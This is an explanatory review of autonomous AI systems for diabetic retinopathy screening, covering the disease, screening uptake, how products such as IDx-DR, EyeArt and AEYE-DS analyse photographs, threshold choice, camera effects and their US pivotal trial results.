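# Autonomous AI systems for diabetic retinopathy screening: validation, approval and regulation

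## What is diabetic retinopathy screening, and what makes a system autonomous?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening means examining people with diabetes at regular intervals, whether or not they have noticed problems with their sight, so that a specialist can treat the damage before they lose vision. Until recently, a trained person always had to examine the retina or a photograph of it. With an autonomous system, staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, software analyses the photographs, and the clinic acts on the result without any clinician interpreting the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the first such system in April 2018.

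### How diabetes damages the retina

Years of high blood sugar damage the retina's smallest vessels. The earliest visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillary walls. Hemorrhages follow, and parts of the retina begin to lose their blood supply. The retina can respond by growing new vessels, a stage called proliferative retinopathy. These fragile vessels can bleed into the gel that fills the eye, and the scar tissue that forms with them can pull the retina away from the wall behind it. At any stage, damaged vessels can also leak fluid into the macula, the central area that people use for reading and recognising faces. The resulting swelling is called diabetic macular edema (DME).

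Diabetic retinopathy is the most frequent cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), part of its yearly standards of care. Reinberg's *Almost 10 million Americans have diabetes-linked eye disease, finds new study* (2023) reports an estimate that about 9.6 million people in the United States, or 26% of those with diabetes, had retinopathy in 2021. Nearly 2 million of them, 5% of people with diabetes, had a form that threatens sight. The share with retinopathy may be higher worldwide. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (Babić, Tomić and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 35 population studies in which 34.6% of people with diabetes had some retinopathy.

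Patients do not notice most of this damage. Microaneurysms and small hemorrhages away from the center of the retina do not blur vision, and even new vessels can grow for some time before one bleeds. A patient can have advanced disease and still have good reading vision. *Barriers to Regular Eye Examination in Individuals with Diabetes*, a survey at a specialist diabetes clinic in Jordan, found that 62% of patients who had never had an eye examination thought they did not need one because they had no symptoms, and 56% said their doctor had never mentioned it.

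Finding the disease early matters because treatment is better at preventing vision loss than at reversing it. In the Diabetic Retinopathy Study, the classic large trial of laser treatment for proliferative disease, severe vision loss occurred in 15.9% of untreated eyes and 6.4% of treated ones. Doctors now also inject anti-VEGF drugs, which block the signal that makes new vessels grow. These drugs are the first choice for most eyes in which edema has reached the center of the macula and reduced vision, and they can restore some of the lost sight.

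Not every early case needs treatment. Injections in eyes that have not yet reached the proliferative stage reduce later vessel growth and edema, but the American Diabetes Association notes that they have not improved vision over two years, and few doctors use them this way. Early detection mostly gives the patient time to lower blood sugar and blood pressure, which slows the disease, and lets a specialist monitor the eye closely enough to treat it at the right time.

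### The severity scale

Researchers grade retinopathy on the ETDRS scale, named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, another of the laser trials. Higher levels mean more severe disease, but level 40 is not twice as bad as level 20. The follow-up advice in the table comes from the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2017), as summarised by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, their report on the first autonomous system.

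| ETDRS level | Stage | Typical findings | Advised follow-up, if there is no edema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | None or mild | Nothing, or microaneurysms alone | Yearly |
| 35 | Moderate, lower end | Some hemorrhages or fatty deposits (exudates) as well | More often than yearly |
| 43 to 47 | Moderate, upper end | More widespread hemorrhages, first abnormal small vessels within the retina | More often than yearly |
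| 53 | Severe non-proliferative | Extensive hemorrhages and vessel changes that point to poor blood supply | Immediate evaluation |
| Above 60 | Proliferative | New vessels, and later bleeding or detachment | Immediate evaluation |

Macular edema is not part of this severity scale because it can appear at any stage. Specialists identify it in two ways. The first uses stereoscopic photographs, which show depth. On these, Abràmoff and colleagues counted edema as clinically significant if thickening or neighbouring exudates lay within 600 micrometres of the center of the macula, or if a thickened zone larger than the optic disc came within one disc's width of it. The second uses optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures retinal thickness directly. Their OCT threshold was an average thickness of 300 micrometres over a central circle one millimetre across. An ordinary fundus photograph,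 a color photograph of the back of the eye, doesn't show depth. A human or machine reading one has to infer edema from the exudates that often accompany it, and some edema has no exudates.

Studies in the field commonly use two thresholds on this scale. More than mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR) means level 35 or higher, or macular edema, in at least one eye. This is the usual threshold for referral to a specialist, and it matches the American Diabetes Association's advice to promptly refer anyone with moderate or worse retinopathy or any macular edema. Vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy (vtDR) means level 53 or higher, or macular edema. Because edema alone satisfies both definitions, a patient at level 20 with macular edema counts as having vtDR, even though a patient at level 47 without edema does not.

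### How people get screened, and how many do not

In the traditional method, the dilated eye examination, an optometrist or ophthalmologist widens the pupils with drops and looks at the retina directly. The American Diabetes Association advises a first examination five years after onset for type 1 diabetes and at diagnosis for type 2, since a patient with type 2 may have had high blood sugar for years without knowing it. After that, it recommends yearly examinations for anyone with retinopathy and allows intervals of one to two years for people with clear results and well-managed blood sugar.

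In photographic screening, a clinic photographs the retina, often without dilating drops, and sends the images to a trained reader elsewhere. The US Veterans Health Administration runs one of the largest services of this kind. Good photographs reveal most clinically important retinopathy, but they do not replace a full eye examination, which also checks for glaucoma, cataract and many other conditions. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, point out that readers often see the images days or weeks later, and discover only then, after the patient has gone home, that some are too poor to grade. Several of them work for a company that sells an autonomous system, so they have a reason to emphasise this problem, but it is real. Babić and colleagues put the usual share of ungradable images in screening programmes at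 3% to 10%.

Some countries have national screening programmes based on photography. England launched one in 2003 and reached full coverage by 2008. The guidance document *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* sets out the steps. The health service identifies everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over from medical records and invites them at least every 24 months. At an appointment of about half an hour, a screener checks their vision on a letter chart, puts in drops and photographs both eyes. Trained graders, most of whom are not doctors, read the images, and the process includes a second reading and an arbitration stage. Retinopathy has since stopped being the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England and Wales. Babić and colleagues credit screening for this, which seems plausible, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of screening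 from that of better diabetes care over the same years. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have no national programme and rely mainly on doctors examining the eyes of patients they happen to see.

Estimates of how many people miss screening vary considerably by source. In the United States, 66.0% of adults with diabetes in 2023 had had an eye examination within the past year, compared with 64.8% in 2019, according to *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes*, a progress page from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion. That leaves about a third without one. These figures come from surveys in which people reported their own examinations, and some may have counted a test for new glasses.

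Health plans' own data look worse. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which compares American health plans, reports in *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes* that about half of the members with diabetes in commercial and Medicaid plans had a retinal examination in 2022, as did about 70% in Medicare plans for older people. Despite two decades of effort, the rate in commercial HMO plans barely changed, from 52.1% in 2001 to 51.6% in 2022. The measure is also lenient, because a patient whose last result was clear needs an examination only every other year to count, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Eye Exam for Patient with Diabetes* explains. But plans can miss examinations that patients paid for elsewhere.

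*Improving Eye Care For People With Diabetes*, from NACDD, an association of state chronic disease directors, reports that 60% of American adults with diabetes miss the yearly examination. Neither series directly supports a figure that high, though a strict yearly count in the plans with the lowest examination rates might come close. The American evidence as a whole suggests that a third to a half miss it.

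Attendance is much higher in England. The programme's official statistics, *Young person and adult screening KPI data*, show that 82.3% of the 3.2 million people invited to routine screening in the year to September 2024 attended, while 9.4% of those eligible had not come in three years. Ireland has a similar national programme, but its uptake was only 54.4% in the first quarter of 2026, well under the programme's own standard of 70%, according to the Irish health service's *Diabetic RetinaScreen Q1 data report 2026* (2026). Attending screening also does not guarantee prompt follow-up. In England, only 67.0% of patients with an urgent referral saw a hospital specialist within six weeks in the summer of 2024.

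### Autonomous and assistive software

Assistive software might outline suspicious spots or sort photographs by urgency, but a clinician still interprets each image and can overrule the software. With an autonomous system, the clinic uses the software's result without anyone interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues treat autonomy as a feature of the use case, one that removes the need for expert review. This seems right because the same algorithm could do either job. A screening programme can also combine the two. If software clears the normal photographs and sends only the rest to human graders, it is autonomous for the patients it clears and assistive for the others.

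The first authorised system, IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore), gives one of two results when the photographs are good enough. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional; otherwise, the clinic should rescreen the patient in 12 months. The system does not give an ETDRS level. A patient with a few microaneurysms gets the same result as a patient with no visible retinopathy, which fits the advice to rescreen both in a year. The result does not cover glaucoma or other eye diseases.

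False referrals and missed cases have very different consequences. If the system refers someone who has no significant disease, a specialist examines that person and corrects the mistake, and the only harm is an unnecessary appointment. If it clears someone who does have significant disease, the next examination is not due for a year, and the patient, who probably feels fine, has been falsely reassured.

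### How to score a screening test

Researchers evaluate a screening test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available diagnosis for each patient. For the first system, certified photographers took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans, and three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote. An ordinary eye examination would have been a poor reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly at the retina detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that ETDRS grading identified.

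Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In screening, sensitivity mainly affects patient safety, while specificity mainly affects how many unnecessary appointments the system creates.

Neither number tells a patient how far to trust a particular result. For that there are the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. Both depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. If *p* is that proportion, then

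$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 90 of those 100 and also 90 of the 900 healthy people, so only half of its positive results are correct. Of the 820 people it clears, 10 have the disease, so almost 99% of its negative results are correct. If 250 of the 1,000 people have the disease instead, the same test is correct in 75% of its positive results and about 96% of its negative ones. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues saw the same effect in practice, where 12.3% of patients had the disease and only 60% of positive results were correct.

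Imageability is the share of patients for whom the system returns a disease result rather than "insufficient quality". It should be reported with sensitivity and specificity because researchers usually calculate those only for patients who got a result. A system that rejected every difficult photograph could look very accurate while leaving many people, particularly those with cataracts, without a result. Those patients still need an in-person eye exam.

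## How does the software turn a photograph into a referral decision?

Ordinary clinic staff run the test. For the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues chose operators who had never photographed an eye and trained them once, for four hours. Operators of the newest US product, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, need at most half an hour of self-training, according to the clearance summary the FDA (2026) published in July. Much of the software therefore helps beginners take a usable photograph, and only part of it checks for disease.

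### From the camera to the result

With IDx-DR, the patient sits at a fundus camera that usually works without dilating drops. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the macula and one on the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each photograph covers 45 degrees of the retina. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to the company's server, which analyzes them.

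The server first checks the quality of the images with a separate algorithm. Several independent detectors test whether the images show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, color balance and exposure are good enough. The operator gets the result in seconds. If the images fail, the operator also learns whether the problem is the field of view, which means re-aiming the camera, or the picture quality.

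The operator gets three attempts to take usable photographs. If all three fail, staff put in tropicamide drops to widen the pupils, wait until the pupils are at least 5 millimetres across or half an hour has passed, and try up to three more times. In the trial, the first attempt worked for 64.7% of participants, and 76.4% did not need drops. Among the remaining 23.6%, the first attempt after drops worked for more than four in five, so a small pupil was probably the main obstacle for most of them. People with cataracts needed more attempts and needed drops more often.

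Some patients get no result even then. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the device consultancy Innolitics in *IDx-DR*, includes a warning that these patients may have cataract or vision-threatening retinopathy and should see an eye care provider. The trial supports this warning, since 10 of the 33 participants whose images were too poor to analyse had more than mild retinopathy. If iPredict-DR can't analyse the images, it automatically recommends referring the patient because of insufficient image quality.

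When the images are good enough, the diagnostic algorithm takes a few seconds. IDx-DR combines all four images into one result for the patient. iPredict-DR analyses each eye and recommends referral if either is positive. Eyenuk's EyeArt gives separate results for each eye and reports vision-threatening disease separately from more-than-mild disease, as its FDA summary on Innolitics shows. A clinic using EyeArt can therefore tell which patients need an urgent appointment, whereas a positive result from IDx-DR covers everything from a few hemorrhages to new vessels that are about to bleed.

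### Two ways to build the diagnostic algorithm

Before modern neural networks, researchers chose which features of a retinal photograph mattered, such as the texture of exudates or the shape of blood vessels, wrote code to measure them, and fed the measurements to a simple classifier. *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* describes several such programs. These early programs tended to raise too many false alarms. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* reports 84% sensitivity and 64% specificity for a 2008 system from Abràmoff's group, and 96.8% sensitivity and 59.4% specificity for the Iowa Detection Program in 2013. At 59.4% specificity, a clinic would refer about four in ten of the patients who don't have significant disease.

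IDx-DR keeps the basic structure of those programs but replaces most of the hand-written parts. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates. Most of them are convolutional neural networks, mathematical functions that combine neighbouring pixels into small patterns and those patterns into larger ones. The microaneurysm detector instead uses an older technique based on a bank of image filters. The developers trained each detector on its own type of lesion, using more than a million small patches cut from retinal photographs. A separately trained algorithm then combines the detectors' outputs into a single judgment about the patient.

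In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google showed in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* that a network could go directly from photograph to grade without the lesion detectors, a design that engineers call end-to-end. They had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade 128,175 photographs, with three to seven grades for each. The network had already been trained to recognise everyday objects. For each photograph, the training program compared the network's grade with the doctors' and slightly adjusted the network's 22 million parameters to reduce the error, and it went through the whole collection many times. The final system averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

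Gulshan and colleagues did not explicitly program their network to detect hemorrhages, but they thought it had probably learned to recognise lesions because the doctors' grades depend on them. Its area under the curve was 0.991 and 0.990 on two separate test sets. This is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

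It's harder to tell whether the other US products have explicit lesion detectors, because the descriptions cited here are not detailed enough. Eyenuk describes EyeArt's analysis engine as an ensemble of "clinically aligned" machine learning algorithms, and iHealthScreen describes iPredict-DR as deep learning with decision modules. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS analyses "specific disease features".

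### Are lesion detectors safer?

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that lesion detectors carry less risk of racial or ethnic bias than end-to-end networks, because the detectors look for signs of diabetic retinopathy that doctors have known for over a century and that are the same in every population. An end-to-end network might instead learn a feature that merely accompanied disease in its training images, such as the look of photographs from one hospital.

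The argument is reasonable, but it covers only the definition of a lesion. A detector also has to find lesions against a background that varies from person to person, which can lead to systematic mistakes. IDx-DR made such mistakes in its trial, where its specificity was higher in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because younger people more often have a shiny membrane on the retina's surface, which the system can mistake for exudates. They found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because only 198 of the analysable participants had the disease and only 12 were Asian.

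End-to-end networks have also performed well in populations that differ from the ones they were trained on. Gulshan and colleagues trained theirs on images from the United States and India, and it did about as well on images from France. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Indigenous Australians, found that the system detected 98.0% of cases of more than mild disease, compared with 87.1% for a retina specialist, though the system's specificity was slightly lower. Neither study rules out bias, but both make it hard to argue that only lesion detectors generalise.

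The second claim is that lesion detectors resist small changes in the image. The evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Shah, Lynch and colleagues, *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, which used photographs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. According to the review *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, these adversarial images reduced accuracy by 45% for image-based networks and by 0.6% for a system built on lesion detectors. One possible reason is that if an alteration defeats one detector, the others may still find enough disease to trigger a referral.

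The gap is large, but the test favoured the lesion-based system because the researchers calculated the alterations using an image-based network. Alterations that fool one network often fool others of similar design, so the result partly reflects how much the lesion-based system differed from the network under attack. Alterations aimed directly at the lesion detectors might have done more damage. Three of the nine authors also worked for IDx, the company that made IDx-DR. The experiment tested adversarial alterations rather than the blur, poor lighting and unfamiliar cameras that affect images in primary care clinics.

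Lesion detectors make the system easier to maintain, because engineers can check which detector caused a mistake and retrain that one. Image-to-grade networks are still criticized as hard to interpret. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, published in 2026, cites a review of 94 studies that called for more interpretability. But the clinic gains little interpretability from lesion detectors, because IDx-DR's result doesn't include the detectors' findings.

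End-to-end training is simpler and lets developers use far more images, because doctors only have to grade each photograph, which is much faster than marking every lesion. The network can also use signs that nobody thought to list. It is not yet known whether end-to-end training makes a system more accurate in the clinic, because each of the trials behind the US authorisations tested only one product. In laboratory tests, an almost identical version of IDx-DR reached an area under the curve of 0.980, close to the figure for Google's system. The two were tested on different images with different graders, so the difference between them means little.

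### Setting the threshold

Inside either kind of system, the last step before the result is a number. Google's network produces a score between 0 and 1 for referable disease, and the system refers the patient if the score *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on *t*:

$$\text{sensitivity}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{disease}), \qquad \text{specificity}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{no disease})$$

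A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to a specialist. Gulshan and colleagues measured this by testing the same network at two thresholds. The table below gives the results for their larger test set, in which 7.8% of the gradable images showed referable disease. Its last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 images.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases per 1,000 images | Needless referrals per 1,000 images |
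|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90.3% | 98.1% | 8 | 18 |
| Lower | 97.5% | 93.4% | 2 | 61 |

Lowering the threshold catches about six more cases but adds about 43 needless referrals, or seven to eight for each extra case. That is probably worthwhile in screening, where a missed case matters far more than a needless appointment.

In principle, the costs determine the threshold. Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that the patient has the disease, a missed case costs *M*, and a needless referral costs *F*. Referring is better whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever

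$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the clinic should refer anyone whose probability of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In practice, developers can't assume that the score is a true probability. Google's team added extra abnormal images to its training set, so 28% of the training images showed referable disease. A network trained that way will probably give scores that are too high for an ordinary clinic. The team instead chose its thresholds by measuring sensitivity and specificity on the development images.

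Human graders also trade sensitivity against specificity, usually without stating it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that in Thailand's national screening programme, human graders reached 74% sensitivity and 98% specificity for referable disease, while an algorithm reached 97% and 96%. The algorithm's gain in sensitivity was too large, for so small a loss in specificity, to come from a different threshold alone, so it was also better at distinguishing people with referable disease from those without it.

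A clinic using IDx-DR can't adjust the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The system's threshold was locked before the trial began, which makes its behaviour predictable. But the clinic receives the result without the underlying score, so it can't see how close a patient was to the threshold. For a borderline patient, a second set of photographs can give a different result. In a small repeatability study, operators put each of 24 participants through the IDx-DR process ten times. All ten results agreed for 23 participants, and the other had nine negative results and one positive.

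### Why a new camera can shift the results

The algorithm works from pixel values, which depend on the camera as well as the eye. Cameras differ in their sensors, lenses, flash and built-in image processing, so two camera models can produce noticeably different pictures of the same retina. If one camera's images tend to score a little higher, the system flags more people both with and without disease, as it would if the threshold were lowered.

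Eyenuk's data may show a small shift of this kind. To add a Topcon camera to the Canon models that EyeArt already worked with, the company photographed the same 171 people with both, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*. For more than mild disease, EyeArt's sensitivity was 95.9% with the Canon and 94.4% with the Topcon. Its specificity was 86.4% with the Canon (34 false alarms among 250 eyes without it) and 91.1% with the Topcon (22 among 248). The confidence intervals overlap, so some or all of the difference could be due to chance, and the results for vision-threatening disease were almost identical. But sensitivity was lower and specificity higher with the Topcon, as they would be if the scores had shifted against a fixed threshold.

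Changing to another camera of the same model matters much less. The IDx-DR repeatability study used two units of one Topcon model, and 99.6% of the results agreed.

Developers can reduce the problem by training on images from the cameras that clinics will use. A team in India did this for a handheld camera, because most earlier algorithms had learned from expensive machines that few clinics in poorer countries own. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that the system reached 93.9% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity on photographs taken by field workers without technical training. AEYE Health calls AEYE-DS "camera agnostic", and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues found it similarly accurate with a desktop and a handheld camera. Results from different operators agreed 95% of the time when they used the handheld camera, compared with 98%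 for the desktop model. Such differences are one reason US authorisations name the cameras that clinics may use.

### One photograph per eye or two

IDx-DR, EyeArt and iPredict-DR all need a macula photograph and a disc photograph of each eye. AEYE-DS needs only the macula photograph, but otherwise follows much the same process, with three attempts, then drops, then three more attempts. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who include staff of the company that makes AEYE-DS, argue that needing only the macula photograph makes the test practical. They say that collecting several good images per eye can take up to 30 minutes, and that needing drops defeats the purpose of a primary care test because only eye care providers can give them.

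About 12% of participants in the AEYE-DS trial needed dilating drops, half the rate in the IDx-DR trial, where staff at the primary care sites also used them. AEYE-DS also needs fewer photographs, so there are fewer chances for one to fail. The difference would probably help a busy clinic, but the two trials enrolled different patients, so they can't show how much of it comes from AEYE-DS's simpler process.

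Using one photograph per eye instead of two seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. AEYE Health tested both versions on the same people. Its reported percentages imply that the one-photograph version caught 53 of 57 people with more than mild disease and wrongly flagged 35 of 405 without it. With two photographs per eye, the system caught 54 and wrongly flagged 46. The second photograph therefore found one more case but added 11 needless referrals, much as a slightly lower threshold would. The Indian study also found small differences, with an area under the curve of 0.99 for both photographs, 0.98 for the macula alone and 0.96 for the disc alone.

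Even two photographs leave out much of the retina. The reference photographs in the IDx-DR trial covered more than twice the area that the system analysed. The system cannot detect disease that lies entirely outside its two photographs.

### What a negative result leaves out

A negative result covers only diabetic retinopathy and macular edema. The FDA authorised IDx-DR with a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma and that patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease. Glaucoma is a disease of the optic nerve, and people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it. Its exclusion can be surprising because half of the photographs are centred on the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma damage.

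In the trial, expert readers noted an enlarged cup, a hollow in the optic disc that can be a sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 participants, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about a third of people with this sign have glaucoma, so perhaps two of those six had undetected glaucoma. The readers also found drusen (small deposits that can signal macular degeneration) or a thinning of the retina's pigment layer in 26 participants, 13 of whom got a negative result. These numbers are too small to give reliable rates.

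The FDA answered that patients should still see an eye care professional as usual, and it counted those visits as a safeguard against missed retinopathy too. But many Americans with diabetes already miss their yearly eye exam, and they are the people a test in primary care is meant to reach. If their result is negative, the test may be their only eye check that year.

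## How were the US-cleared systems tested, and how accurate were they?

Each of the four companies with a US-cleared system first tested it on hundreds of people with diabetes. In the main trials, the systems flagged 86% to 94% of cases of more than mild retinopathy and cleared 86% to 92% of people or eyes without it. These results can't be compared directly because the companies enrolled different patients and treated unreadable photographs differently, and one of them scored single eyes instead of whole patients.

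### What the trials had in common

The trials mostly followed the same design. Researchers enrolled adults with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and, in most cases, no diagnosis of retinopathy. A staff member, often someone who had never photographed a retina, took the pictures and ran the software. Graders at a specialised reading center, who didn't know the software's result, set the reference standard using wide-field stereoscopic photographs and usually OCT scans, as in the IDx-DR trial. The University of Wisconsin's reading center did the grading for IDx-DR, EyeArt and iPredict-DR.

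Researchers generally excluded people with persistent vision loss and anyone who had already had laser treatment or eye injections. These people need a specialist whatever a screening test finds. People under treatment also tend to have advanced disease that is easy to see, so a trial with many of them would show a higher sensitivity than the same software could reach in a primary care clinic. This distortion is called spectrum bias.

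### IDx-DR

IDx enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017, and 819 of them had both a reading-center grade and a disease result from the software. Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%.

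None of the 25 people IDx-DR missed had retinopathy at level 43 or above, and it flagged all 16 with proliferative disease. Macular edema was harder to detect. OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the macula in 19 people, but the expert readers recognised it in only six of them from the stereoscopic photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. Its photographs don't show depth, so it probably flagged most of these people for other lesions.

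IDx had discussed its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA in advance. Both results exceeded these goals, but the formal statistical test only required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 82% to 93%, so the true figure could still be slightly below 85%.

Measuring sensitivity requires enough people with the disease, and most primary care patients don't have it. The plan for this trial called for 149 people who did. So partway through, a statistician who couldn't see any results activated enrichment, in which the clinics looked for people with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 participants. Of them, 101 (32%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500.

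Enriching the trial with high-risk recruits made disease more common, which raised the positive predictive value. IDx-DR's was 73% in the trial, but it would have been about 67% with the same sensitivity and specificity if only 19% of people had the disease. Enrichment also changed the mix of people without referable disease. People with very high blood sugar are more likely to have a few microaneurysms, and are probably harder to clear than people with spotless retinas. The trial's statisticians had planned a correction for this, which raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned no such correction for sensitivity. Any extra severe cases among the high-risk recruits will have raised sensitivity somewhat, because IDx-DR flagged every severe case.

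The analysis excludes 73 people who completed the trial but lacked either a reading-center grade or a disease result. About 48% of them had a clouded lens or one that the readers couldn't assess, compared with 10% of those analyzed. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of those analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two percentages suggests there was one.

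The FDA summary on Innolitics gives a worst case for the 35 people the reading center couldn't grade. If all of them had more than mild retinopathy, sensitivity would fall to 80.7% and specificity would stay at about 90%. Abràmoff and colleagues report the same percentages, but they count 40 ungraded people and assume the software was wrong about every one of them. That assumption would also have lowered specificity, so the FDA's description fits the percentages better. The 80.7% is a lower limit, and the true sensitivity is probably well above it. If the ungraded people resembled everyone else in the trial, only eight or nine of the 35 had more than mild retinopathy.

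This worst case leaves out the ten people with more than mild retinopathy whose photographs the software rejected. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%, though clinics should refer such patients anyway.

### EyeArt

Eyenuk's trial ran from April 2017 to May 2018, with 942 participants at 15 sites. The sites included ophthalmology and retina practices as well as primary care clinics, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a later analysis of the trial. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) gives the main results for the 893 people who met the criteria and completed the trial. About 23% of them had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the IDx-DR trial.

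Because EyeArt gives a result for each eye, Eyenuk measured accuracy per eye, using 1,786 eyes from 893 patients. Without dilating drops, EyeArt detected more than mild disease with 95.5% sensitivity and 85.0% specificity, and vision-threatening disease with 95.1% sensitivity and 89.0% specificity. The goals were sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 82.5%, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*. The software could grade 87.4% of eyes without drops. Dilating the pupils when it failed raised this to 97.4%, with similar accuracy.

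The FDA summary on Innolitics covers fewer people, 655, because Eyenuk limited the analysis to match the patients for whom EyeArt is meant. It excluded 122 people from retina practices, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, 24 who were younger than 22, and 45 who were ineligible or didn't finish. Among the remaining patients' eyes, EyeArt flagged 168 of 178 with more than mild disease (94.4% sensitivity) and gave a negative result for 922 of 1,068 without it (86.3% specificity). Excluding the patients from retina practices, who could have inflated the sensitivity, hardly changed it.

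Only a small part of the trial resembles ordinary screening. The sites enrolled patients in sequence for the first several months, but Eyenuk then allowed them to favour people with long-standing diabetes, insulin treatment or high blood sugar. Just 45 of the 655 participants enrolled at primary care sites during the first period. EyeArt flagged all 11 of their 90 eyes that had more than mild disease, but a result from 11 eyes is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 74%. Specificity was 92.0% in this group and 85.6% at primary care sites after the enrolment change. This is consistent with high-risk patients being harder to clear, though the first figure comes from only 75 eyes.

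EyeArt's separate result for vision-threatening disease produces many false alarms. In the 655 people, it flagged 38 of the 41 eyes that had such disease and cleared 1,102 of the 1,189 that didn't. But only about 3% of eyes had it, so 38 of the 125 flagged eyes (30%) were true cases. Some of the other 87 may have had moderate disease that needed an ordinary referral. If a clinic booked an urgent appointment after every such result, most of those appointments would be unnecessary.

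Eyenuk later improved the software's image-quality check and ran the new version on the stored photographs of the same 655 people. The share of eyes with a result rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, while accuracy hardly changed (FDA, 2023). In the separate study that added a Topcon camera, Eyenuk recalculated accuracy by counting every unreadable eye as a mistake. This lowered sensitivity with the Topcon only slightly, from 94.4% to 91.9%, and specificity from 91.1% to 89.7%, because the software rejected few photographs.

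### AEYE-DS

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues published three studies of AEYE-DS together in August 2026, nearly four years after the FDA first cleared the product. The studies' settings included hospitals, research centers and primary care clinics, and novices took one photograph of each eye. The first study, AEYE-1, ran from October 2020 to November 2021 at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel, using a Topcon desktop camera. Its accuracy analysis covered 462 of the 517 participants, according to a digest of the FDA summary on Innolitics. AEYE-DS flagged 53 of the 57 people with more than mild retinopathy (93.0%) and correctly gave negative results to 370 of the 405 without it (91.4%).

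AEYE Health's goals for AEYE-DS were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals (83.3% and 88.2%) were above both. The version that uses two photographs per eye had a specificity of about 88.6% but fell slightly short of the specificity goal, so the company probably applied its goals to the lower end of the interval. If so, AEYE-DS had to pass a stricter test than IDx-DR did.

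The other two studies used the handheld Optomed Aurora camera. In AEYE-2, operators photographed 317 of the AEYE-1 participants again, and sensitivity was 92% and specificity 94%. AEYE-3 enrolled new people at five US sites between March and September 2023. Among 362 participants, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 89%. The confidence intervals for sensitivity began at 79% in AEYE-2 and 80% in AEYE-3, so the true sensitivity could be just below the 82% goal. The FDA has since added the Aurora to the cameras cleared for use with AEYE-DS, according to its clearance letter.

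In all three studies, AEYE-DS flagged everyone with retinopathy at level 43 or above. But the studies included only about 900 different people. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report more than 1,200 patients because they count the AEYE-2 participants twice. Few participants had the disease, so one more missed case in AEYE-1 would have lowered its sensitivity by almost two percentage points.

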